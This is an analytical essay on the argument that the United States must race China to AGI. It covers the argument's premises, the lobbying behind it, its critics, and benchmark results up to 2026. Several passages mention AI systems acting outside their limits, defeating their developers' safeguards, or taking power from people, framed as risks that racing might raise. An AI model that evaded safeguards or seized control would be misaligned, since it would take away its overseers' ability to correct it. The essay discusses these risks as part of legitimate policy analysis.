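# The claim that AGI is imminent and the China-race case for building it quickly

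## The argument and its premises

The China-race argument is that the United States must build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as it can, because China will otherwise build it first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, two researchers who find the story misleading, wrote in The Wire China that American technologists and policymakers have spoken of such a race since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Companies have used the argument to ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted data. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Some proponents mean superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The competitors are the laboratories that train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date.

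In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AGI, or something as powerful, is near.
2. Whoever gets it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. China is close behind and would take the lead if the United States slowed down.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of hurrying.
5. So the United States should build as fast as it can.

Proponents seldom spell out all five premises. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the view from four assumptions before arguing against it: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it brings dominance, a nation's security depends on who achieves that dominance, and some rival is racing or probably will. They omit the risk of hurrying from these assumptions because they use it as their first objection.

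### The premises one by one

"Near" here means within a few years. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the American laboratory Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. (DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory.) Other writers use different thresholds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "AGI" for systems that can automate most of the tasks people do, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require a system to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive field.

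The argument must use the same definition of AGI in its first two premises, but a definition that makes one more plausible makes the other less so. If AGI means a system that equals an average office worker, it may well be near, but it would not obviously give anyone mastery over rivals. A more demanding definition makes that advantage easier to believe in and the early date harder. Whether a particular model deserves the name AGI matters less because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, any AI powerful enough to bring dominance would serve the argument equally well.

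Two measures of progress come up often in disputes about how near AGI is, though neither defines a threshold for AGI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from results on 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. The second measure, a time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

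The second premise, in its strong form, is that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. Amadori and colleagues call this belief the "dominance doctrine" and reconstruct its reasoning from proponents' writings. In this reasoning, AI systems at some point become able to do most or all of the work of AI research. Progress then depends on how good the systems are at research rather than on the number and skill of human researchers, so the side with the better systems also improves faster, and a small lead grows. The leader next uses its systems to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences strong enough to undo nuclear deterrence, or huge coordinated drone swarms. Finally, it uses this superiority, or the threat of it, to shut down every other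 AI programme, which makes its position permanent.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first stage, in which AI speeds up AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations has published the obvious challenge, which is to explain what would put the winner in a categorically different situation if the other country reached AGI perhaps six months later. Proponents answer that runaway research would. Without it, the leader has an ordinary head start, which rivals can reduce by copying. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects on this ground that competitors can and will replicate AGI. Amodei was more careful than the doctrine in its pure form, calling it at least a possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

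The doctrine also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues find that this is the main point dividing believers in dominance from believers in extinction. Both groups expect very powerful AI soon, but they disagree about whether anyone will remain in control of it.

"China is close behind and would take the lead" contains two claims. The first is about lag, the number of months between one side reaching a level of capability and the other side reaching it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes Chinese laboratories' closeness to talent, gaps in American controls on chip exports, and distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic regards compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, as China's main shortage.

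To take the lead, China would need both the ability and the desire to do so, and a short lag does not establish either. A laboratory that keeps up partly by distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it may be able to follow closely but not overtake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the desire to lead as a separate assumption, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke deny that China is racing to AGI at all.

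The fourth premise sets one danger against another. On the Chinese side of the scale Anthropic puts automated repression, which would free authoritarian rulers from their dependence on human enforcers, along with military advantage and the power to shape the rules for AI everywhere. It adds that Chinese laboratories lag behind American ones in safety practice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fill the other side with catastrophes that they think racing makes likelier:

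- an AI system with the wrong goals takes power from people;
- a small group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else;
- a nation starts a war to stop a rival from reaching AGI;
- one disruption follows another until social systems collapse;
- people hand over decisions bit by bit until they no longer control their own institutions.

Defenders of racing say that safety research needs the most capable models to study, and perhaps to do some of the work, so slowing the development of those models would slow safety research too. They also say that racing would bring the medical and economic benefits of AGI sooner.

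The case for hurrying depends on how much hurrying changes the chance of each danger, as well as on how bad each would be. Suppose that hurrying lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by p and raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by r, and let L and C be the harm that each would do. On these two considerations alone, hurrying makes sense only if p × L is greater than r × C. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be terrible can therefore still reject hurrying because it would hardly change who leads. The comparison also depends on whose harm is counted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum test the argument against American self-interest; a moral version would have to show that an American win is better for the world.

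The four premises don't establish the conclusion on their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two priorities that follow from a decision to race, which are to do nothing that slows your own frontier development and to try to slow your competitor's. A country can pursue the second without the first. Amodei argues for chip controls in his essay, and Anthropic's main remedies are tighter controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Anthropic also warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. On that reasoning, a country could widen its lead by holding back its rival, then use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously. To conclude that the United States should build AGI "as fast as it can", a proponent also has to show that American speed would protect the lead better than chip controls or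 an agreement with China, an option also examined in formal models of races.

### Two finish lines

In another version of the argument, the goal is for most of the world to run on American chips, models and applications (the "stack", in the industry's term) and follow American standards, rather than to reach AGI. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, said he would count it as a win if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, according to MeriTalk. The White House's *AI Action Plan* says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to AGI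 with a "diffusion marathon", where diffusion is the spread of AI through an economy.

Sacks's position is the clearest evidence that this version of the argument does not require AGI to be imminent. In an August 2025 post, he called AGI overhyped, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same post, reproduced in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), doubted that a single superintelligence would capture all the value, but still spoke of helping America "win the AI race".

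The stack version keeps the other premises but changes what they mean. The lasting advantage comes from customers and standards, because a country whose offices and ministries run on one supplier's chips and models may find it expensive to switch. China has to be a close competitor for those customers, so the chipmaker Huawei's sales and the spread of free Chinese models matter more than China's lag at the frontier. A Chinese-run market has to be worse than the risk of selling and deploying quickly. The conclusion also shifts towards building data centres, exporting the stack and getting people to use it. Training the next frontier model a few months sooner is only one way to help achieve this.

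Policy on chip sales can depend heavily on whether the goal of the race is AGI or market share. Amodei expected AGI within a few years and thought access to millions of chips would decide whether China had it too, so he wanted the sales stopped. He also argued that the sales are self-defeating even if the goal is market share, because exported chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan countered that American sales slow Huawei's growth by taking revenue from it. He suggested measuring market share by counting the tokens (fragments of text) that models process, though Axios noted that this is difficult to do for Chinese systems.

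If the first premise is false, and AGI is decades away or never comes, the AGI version of the argument loses most of its force. Today's lag is weak evidence of who will lead in 2050, and a six-month delay for safety matters little over so long a wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if winning brings no decisive advantage, the contest is hardly a race, because it has no defined goal (as with competition over GDP) and the loser may catch up in time. There would still be a case for strong research and industry, as there is for any important technology.

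The stack version of the argument remains almost intact. Its urgency is commercial, because customers are choosing suppliers now. But it does not support Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the free world's survival is at stake.

Anthropic's position has elements of both. It says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first and expects transformative AI by 2028, so its argument still depends heavily on an early date. But one of its examples does not depend on AGI. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help, and if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese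 government would have had first use of it. If this is right, a frontier lead has some military value even if AGI is far off, though the example does not show how long that value would last.

### Two kinds of setback

A laboratory can release a model that does less than people expected. It can also discover that a model has acted outside its limits, and pause training or delay a release until it has better safeguards.

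Weak capability counts against the claim that AGI is near. It also makes the second premise less likely on a short timescale, since systems that improve slowly will not soon take over AI research. Proponents can reply by appealing to hidden progress, meaning capability that someone attributes to a laboratory or a country but that no public release has shown. On this account, the laboratory's best work is in a model that it has trained and may use internally but has not released. Alternatively, proponents can say that a stalled American frontier gives China time to catch up, which makes speed more urgent. This second reply defends the third premise by giving up the first, because dominance through AGI is probably not a few years off if the frontier really has stalled.

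Safety failures bear mainly on the fourth premise, because they are evidence about how much risk hurrying adds. They do not undermine the claim that AGI is near, and may even strengthen it, because a system must be capable to defeat its developers' safeguards. They also weaken the second premise, which assumes that a country can control its AGI, because a country gains no dominance from a system it cannot direct. If a laboratory pauses in response to a failure, the pause partly tests whether China takes the lead when Americans slow down, provided that it lasts long enough and other American laboratories do not carry on as before.

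In the stack version of the argument, both kinds of setback matter largely because customers may buy less of a weak product or avoid one they do not trust.

### What could test each premise

| Premise | Evidence for the AGI version | Evidence for the stack version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI or its equal is near | Benchmarks, time horizons and expert forecasts; independent checks on claims about unreleased models | None: this version does without the premise |
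| 2. The first to get it gains a lasting advantage | Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research; formal models; the history of earlier technological leads | Whether buyers stay with their first supplier |
| 3. China is close behind and would take the lead | Measurements of lag; Chinese documents, spending and conduct; estimates of what a US slowdown would do | Shares of the world market for chips and models |
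| 4. A Chinese lead is worse than the risk of hurrying | The record of safety failures; safety practice in both countries; formal models of racing | The same safety record, against the harm from lost markets |

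## What politicians, companies and lobbyists have said

Talk of an AI race with China began before ChatGPT, though AGI became part of it only later. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Since then, people have cited the race to argue for weaker privacy rules, larger defence budgets, both tighter and looser controls on chip exports, fewer safety laws and more data centres.

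### From Facebook's hearing to the chip controls

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used China as an argument against regulation when he testified before the Senate in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting work on facial recognition, for example, would make Americans fall behind them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also quotes his notes for the hearing, which included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. His argument was about privacy and antitrust law and did not depend on AGI. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* lists the same two fields, along with industrial policy, as areas where companies and security officials have used the race as an argument.

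Defence suppliers wanted the government to spend more on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country quickest to adopt AI for warfare would win. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

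In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission.

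Transformer reports that fear of AGI was part of the motive for the controls, and that this fear grew among senior officials after ChatGPT. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters who recalled that President Biden's aides were "unusually blunt in private" and calculated every move to keep China from reaching AGI first. This suggests that the officials believed what they said, since in private they played down the other worries they raised in public. But a background briefing to journalists is not entirely private, and the officials' sincerity would not show that they were right about China.

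### 2023 and 2024: safety laws and a "Manhattan Project"

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, but that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. A month earlier, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, had launched a framework for AI legislation. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead" and set the rules, and gave this as a reason for Congress to write its own.

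The investor Marc Andreessen wrote an essay against AI safety regulation in which he called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site urged Californians to tell their assembly members that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

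Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* the same year. He proposed a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure to stay ahead of the Chinese state, which he expected to recognise the importance of AGI. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund of the same name, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

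In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made it its top recommendation that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and published his findings in Obsolete as *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report had 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the programme, and none of those mentions supported Helberg's claim.

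Lovely also found technical mistakes:

- The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.
- It called OpenAI "a closed model", though OpenAI is a company.
- It wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into" text and images, which doesn't mean anything.
- It defined AGI both as AI that is as good as or better than humans and as AI that surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task".

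The first three mistakes, such as garbling a product name, make the commission look careless, but it could still be right about China. The fourth is more serious because it leaves the programme's goal undefined. The missing evidence weakens the commission's case most, since the commission had every reason to publish proof that China was racing to build AGI if it had any. Obsolete claims only that the commission had not shown that China was racing, not that China wasn't.

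### The second Trump administration

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". A few days later Schumer told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). He wanted both parties to do more on AI together.

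The White House then asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, and the companies' replies in March 2025 are the fullest record of what they wanted. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited it in support of every proposal, including more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also objected to a "patchwork" of state laws, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted faster approval of energy projects, and warned that developers might otherwise move abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them.

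Congress took up the complaint about state laws in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing, saying the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes the head of a trade organisation who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down".

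The White House published the Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. It opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The White House used that premise to justify removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up infrastructure permits and buying more AI for the government, above all for the Pentagon. It also wanted to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from federal AI safety guidance.

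Some officials have openly described a trade-off between speed and safety. Vice President Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend.) His statement repeats the fourth premise of the China-race argument almost word for word, but he said only that "we must accept" it and did not estimate either risk.

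Industry-funded groups have used the China argument in elections and local disputes. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to oppose, among other things, policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". By spring 2026 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, was using the argument against people who did not want data centres near their homes, claiming that Beijing was trying to "talk us into handcuffing ourselves". The experts consulted for *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) thought it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving the opposition, though Chinese state media do exploit existing disputes.

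### September 2026

The case for building AGI quickly to beat China faced its strongest challenge so far on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on the leading laboratories to slow down and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. All three headed companies that had much to gain from the race, which politicians continued to support.

The next day Trump said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He likened AI's critics to "very negative forces". On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a middle position, saying that laboratories should answer for what they create but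 that America had to stay ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports both men's remarks. Chen and Qi write for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and took these remarks from Reuters.

The refusal to slow down did not rule out talks. Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington on 25 September. In mid-November, according to Liu and Widder, the two were about to meet again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, where AI was expected to be on the agenda.

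Chris Brose, president of the autonomous-weapons maker Anduril, accepted that AI calls for as much care as is humanly possible, but said that the United States could not slow down. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) sets out his reasoning. Brose argued that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could catch up by building more, but that a lost lead in AI may be "never recoverable" because better AI helps to build better AI. The dominance doctrine rests on the same reasoning.

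Proponents also don't expect an agreement to solve the problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that American companies would obey an AI treaty because American courts would enforce it, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. It compares China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control. By this reasoning, China would gain from a slowdown that bound only other countries, because it is behind in models and hardware.

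Together, these points make a serious argument, even if China isn't racing today. The argument requires only that China might start, that nobody could reliably verify a promise not to, and that whoever comes second might never catch up. If so, even a modest chance of losing the lead matters a great deal. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, who rejects the strategy of maximum speed, grants that it "reflects genuine strategic concerns" and that the competition is real.

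But Brose is reasoning about a country that has fallen behind, and Trump himself says the United States is ahead. The argument doesn't settle the factual question of how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead. If AI already compounds in the way Brose describes, that lead should be growing, and measurements of China's lag can show whether it is. Losing control of a very capable system might also be just as permanent as falling behind China, so irreversibility alone isn't a reason to favour speed.

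### Opposite policies from the same premise

The race with China settles little about chip export policy, because people use it to argue both for and against controls. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, wants tighter controls because he sees compute as China's main bottleneck. He cites an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, and writes that this advantage will last only if policy preserves it. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to make its own.

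The second view gained influence under Trump. Phenomenal World (2025) described a shift from withholding chips to exporting the whole "American AI technology stack". In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes such sales as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

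That inference is right about a race to AGI, but chip sales may make sense in the contest for market share. In *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, for instance, McBride worries that China will spread its AI through industry and abroad faster than the United States does. A call to beat China supports Nvidia's lobbying and Anthropic's equally well if it doesn't state the goal.

In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a discussion from June 2026, the panellist Edelman said that the race with China was not the motivating element in most American policy. He thought people overrate it because it is simpler than the economic reality. If he is right, refuting the race argument would change fewer decisions than its critics hope.

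### Two studies of the rhetoric

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and a fourth author, is a history of who promoted the race and what they wanted from it. It sets out speeches, testimony, lobbying campaigns and company submissions in date order, alongside the speakers' investments, contracts and former employers. The fourth author summarised much of it for Transformer.

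Two main groups have promoted the China-race case. Under Biden, the influential voices were Schmidt, the research organisations CSET and RAND, and Amodei, who in 2024 proposed an alliance of democracies that would scale up quickly while denying chips to rivals. Many in this group thought AGI was near, and their policy was containment. Under Trump, influence passed to people with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Several of Trump's officials reject the claim that AGI is imminent, and their policy is deregulation and exports. They kept the slogan of a race with China but partly reversed the policy on chips.

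These documents show who said what, and that the statements often served the speakers' interests. They are weaker evidence that the lobbying influenced policy, because the governments might have adopted the same policies without it. The history also covers only people who invoked China, so it doesn't show how often companies lobbied for the same things without mentioning China.

The critics take money from the foundation that paid for part of the influence they criticise. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits Transformer. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic.

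Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University with affiliations at Yale and Singapore Management University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win it. He calls trading safety rules for an advantage in the race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. He tests the third assumption over three periods, looking at cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons, and finally AGI.

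Abiri rejects all three. His main evidence against durable leads comes from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. These figures somewhat exaggerate the convergence, because scores bunch together once the leading models get close to the maximum. They also come from a period when people still did most of the research. Brose's claim is about what happens once AI does that work, so past convergence can't rule it out.

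The case against the second assumption is weaker. Abiri notes that much of the research on whether regulation hinders innovation concerns environmental rules. Those studies suggest that these rules usually harm competitiveness only slightly, but licensing frontier models may not have the same effect as limiting car emissions. His conclusion depends most on the third assumption, which would fail if quick deployment gave terrorists and rival states the same dangerous capabilities a few months later.

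The two accounts also disagree about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written elsewhere that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Abiri finds a narrower version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing, where regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI but kept strict controls on content. He admits his evidence on Chinese motives is circumstantial. Both may be right, since a government can loosen its rules to compete in AI without trying to be the first to reach superintelligence.

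### What a speaker's interest proves

Many critics infer that these claims are false from the fact that the people making them profit. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, from October 2026, calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". Much of its support for this is that AI is unpopular and its builders need a justification. One of its examples is Kevin O'Leary, a businessman planning a very large data centre in Utah against local opposition, who told CNN viewers that they would let China take over if they stopped building data centres.

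O'Leary's interest is a good reason not to take his word for it. Probability theory shows how far that reason goes. Testimony should change the odds on a claim by the ratio

P(he says it, if it is true) ÷ P(he says it, if it is false).

If O'Leary would say the same thing whether or not the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his statement doesn't change the odds. His statement would count against the claim only if he were more likely to make it when the claim is false, and a financial interest alone doesn't imply that. His interest also doesn't affect the strength of any evidence he might offer. The reliability of Feith's chip estimates depends on the method behind them, not on who benefits from citing them.

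The argument from motive can also be used against every side. If a profit motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both the case for racing and the case for slowing down. In September 2026, critics used the argument against people who wanted to slow down. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and quoted Sacks, who called the proposal "regulatory capture". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has its own interest in saying so.

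A speaker's motive helps most in deciding what to check. When Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI project, he was also asking for billions in public money, so the sensible response was to look for the project. Motive also matters when a speaker has a reason to present evidence and could have done so, but presents none. A listener can learn very little from a company's slogan about China, but the Review Commission wanted to convince Congress and had 793 pages in which to do it, so its failure to cite any sign of a Chinese race to AGI counts modestly against the claim.

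## Public benchmarks and expert forecasts of AGI

The claim that AGI is near suffered two public setbacks before the safety failures of 2026. The first came in November 2024 and concerned pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text from a very large collection. Laboratories had improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. That month, The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (2024) that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese laboratory 01.AI, returned from Silicon Valley the same month and said that GPT-5's training had not gone smoothly. In his account, translated on the web page *GPT 5*, OpenAI had released a model called o1 to secure funding.

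OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and other laboratories soon did the same. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The reports may have been right about pretraining, but they were misleading about AI as a whole, because laboratories had found another way to improve their models.

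### GPT-5 and "effectively proven wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after setting very high expectations, and many people found it a modest step. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called GPT-5 the "central icon" of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, and said the attempt hadn't worked. Sriram Krishnan of the White House wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

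The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the newspapers in *GPT 5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, then replied to Krishnan and collected other people's replies in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025). He conceded that OpenAI had overhyped the model and botched the launch, but mainly argued that GPT-5 looked like a small advance because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, including o1 and o3, so users had already seen most of the improvement. A commentator called Prinz said the verdict depended on OpenAI's decision to give the name "GPT-5" to a cheap, fast model, when it could have given it to o3 four months earlier or to a stronger reasoning model some months later. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought the model was a reasonable improvement, in line with the existing trend, and no reason to change one's mind much in either direction.

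Epoch AI's scores roughly support Miles. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150. From o1 to GPT-5, scores rose by about 12 points a year, slightly below the trend but far from a plateau.

Zvi thought Krishnan's remark was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, but indefensible if it meant within several years, the period that matters for policy. He also doubted the earliest predicted dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just repeated that "powerful AI" would be buildable by the end of 2026, and Zvi said he would be very surprised if it were.

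The disappointment probably changed little in Washington. *GPT 5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* points out that the administration had made market share its goal months earlier.

### The test results of 2026

Results in 2026 went against the idea that AI progress had stalled. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, released ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments, but the best AI model at launch scored 0.5 percent. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent.

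On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that shows it each new observation, records earlier moves and carries out the action it chooses. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models because it doesn't favour any company. The same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. The difference suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of a long session. It doesn't measure progress over time, since both scores come from the same model on the same day.

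In *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers told Live Science that Astra's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of its prompts. That is a fair objection to the 99.9 percent score, but prompt optimisation does much less to explain a rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in under six months. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, which the scores alone can't rule out.

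FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, which are at research level but have definite answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Astra solved 97.6 percent of the corrected set in September and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. The two percentages come from different versions of the set, and a model gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose official answer is wrong. The corrections could therefore explain some of the rise, but not most of it.

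The ECI shows steadier progress because it combines many tests. Astra scored 167, 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So frontier models kept improving at the faster pace after GPT-5, without clearly speeding up again. But points on the index don't correspond to jobs or skills, and nobody knows what score an AGI would get.

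METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures time horizons, mostly on software tasks. Its published figures for a 50 percent chance of success are:

| Model | Released or tested | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

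The first two figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months.

METR can't measure horizons much longer than the one in the last row. To estimate a horizon, it fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the success rate crosses 50 percent. This works only if some tasks are long enough that the model often fails them. METR has too few such tasks and says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The measure that proponents of short timelines cite most therefore can't show whether progress has sped up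 or slowed since the spring of 2026.

A high score on any of these measures is weak evidence of AGI. An AGI would do well on ARC-AGI-3, so the low scores of March 2026 were strong evidence that no AGI existed. A high score removes that evidence, but a system could get one just by being good at short, self-contained problems with clear answers. Most jobs include work that is hard to score, such as deciding which problem is worth solving, and tests that a computer can mark tend to leave such work out.

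### Reliability and research speed

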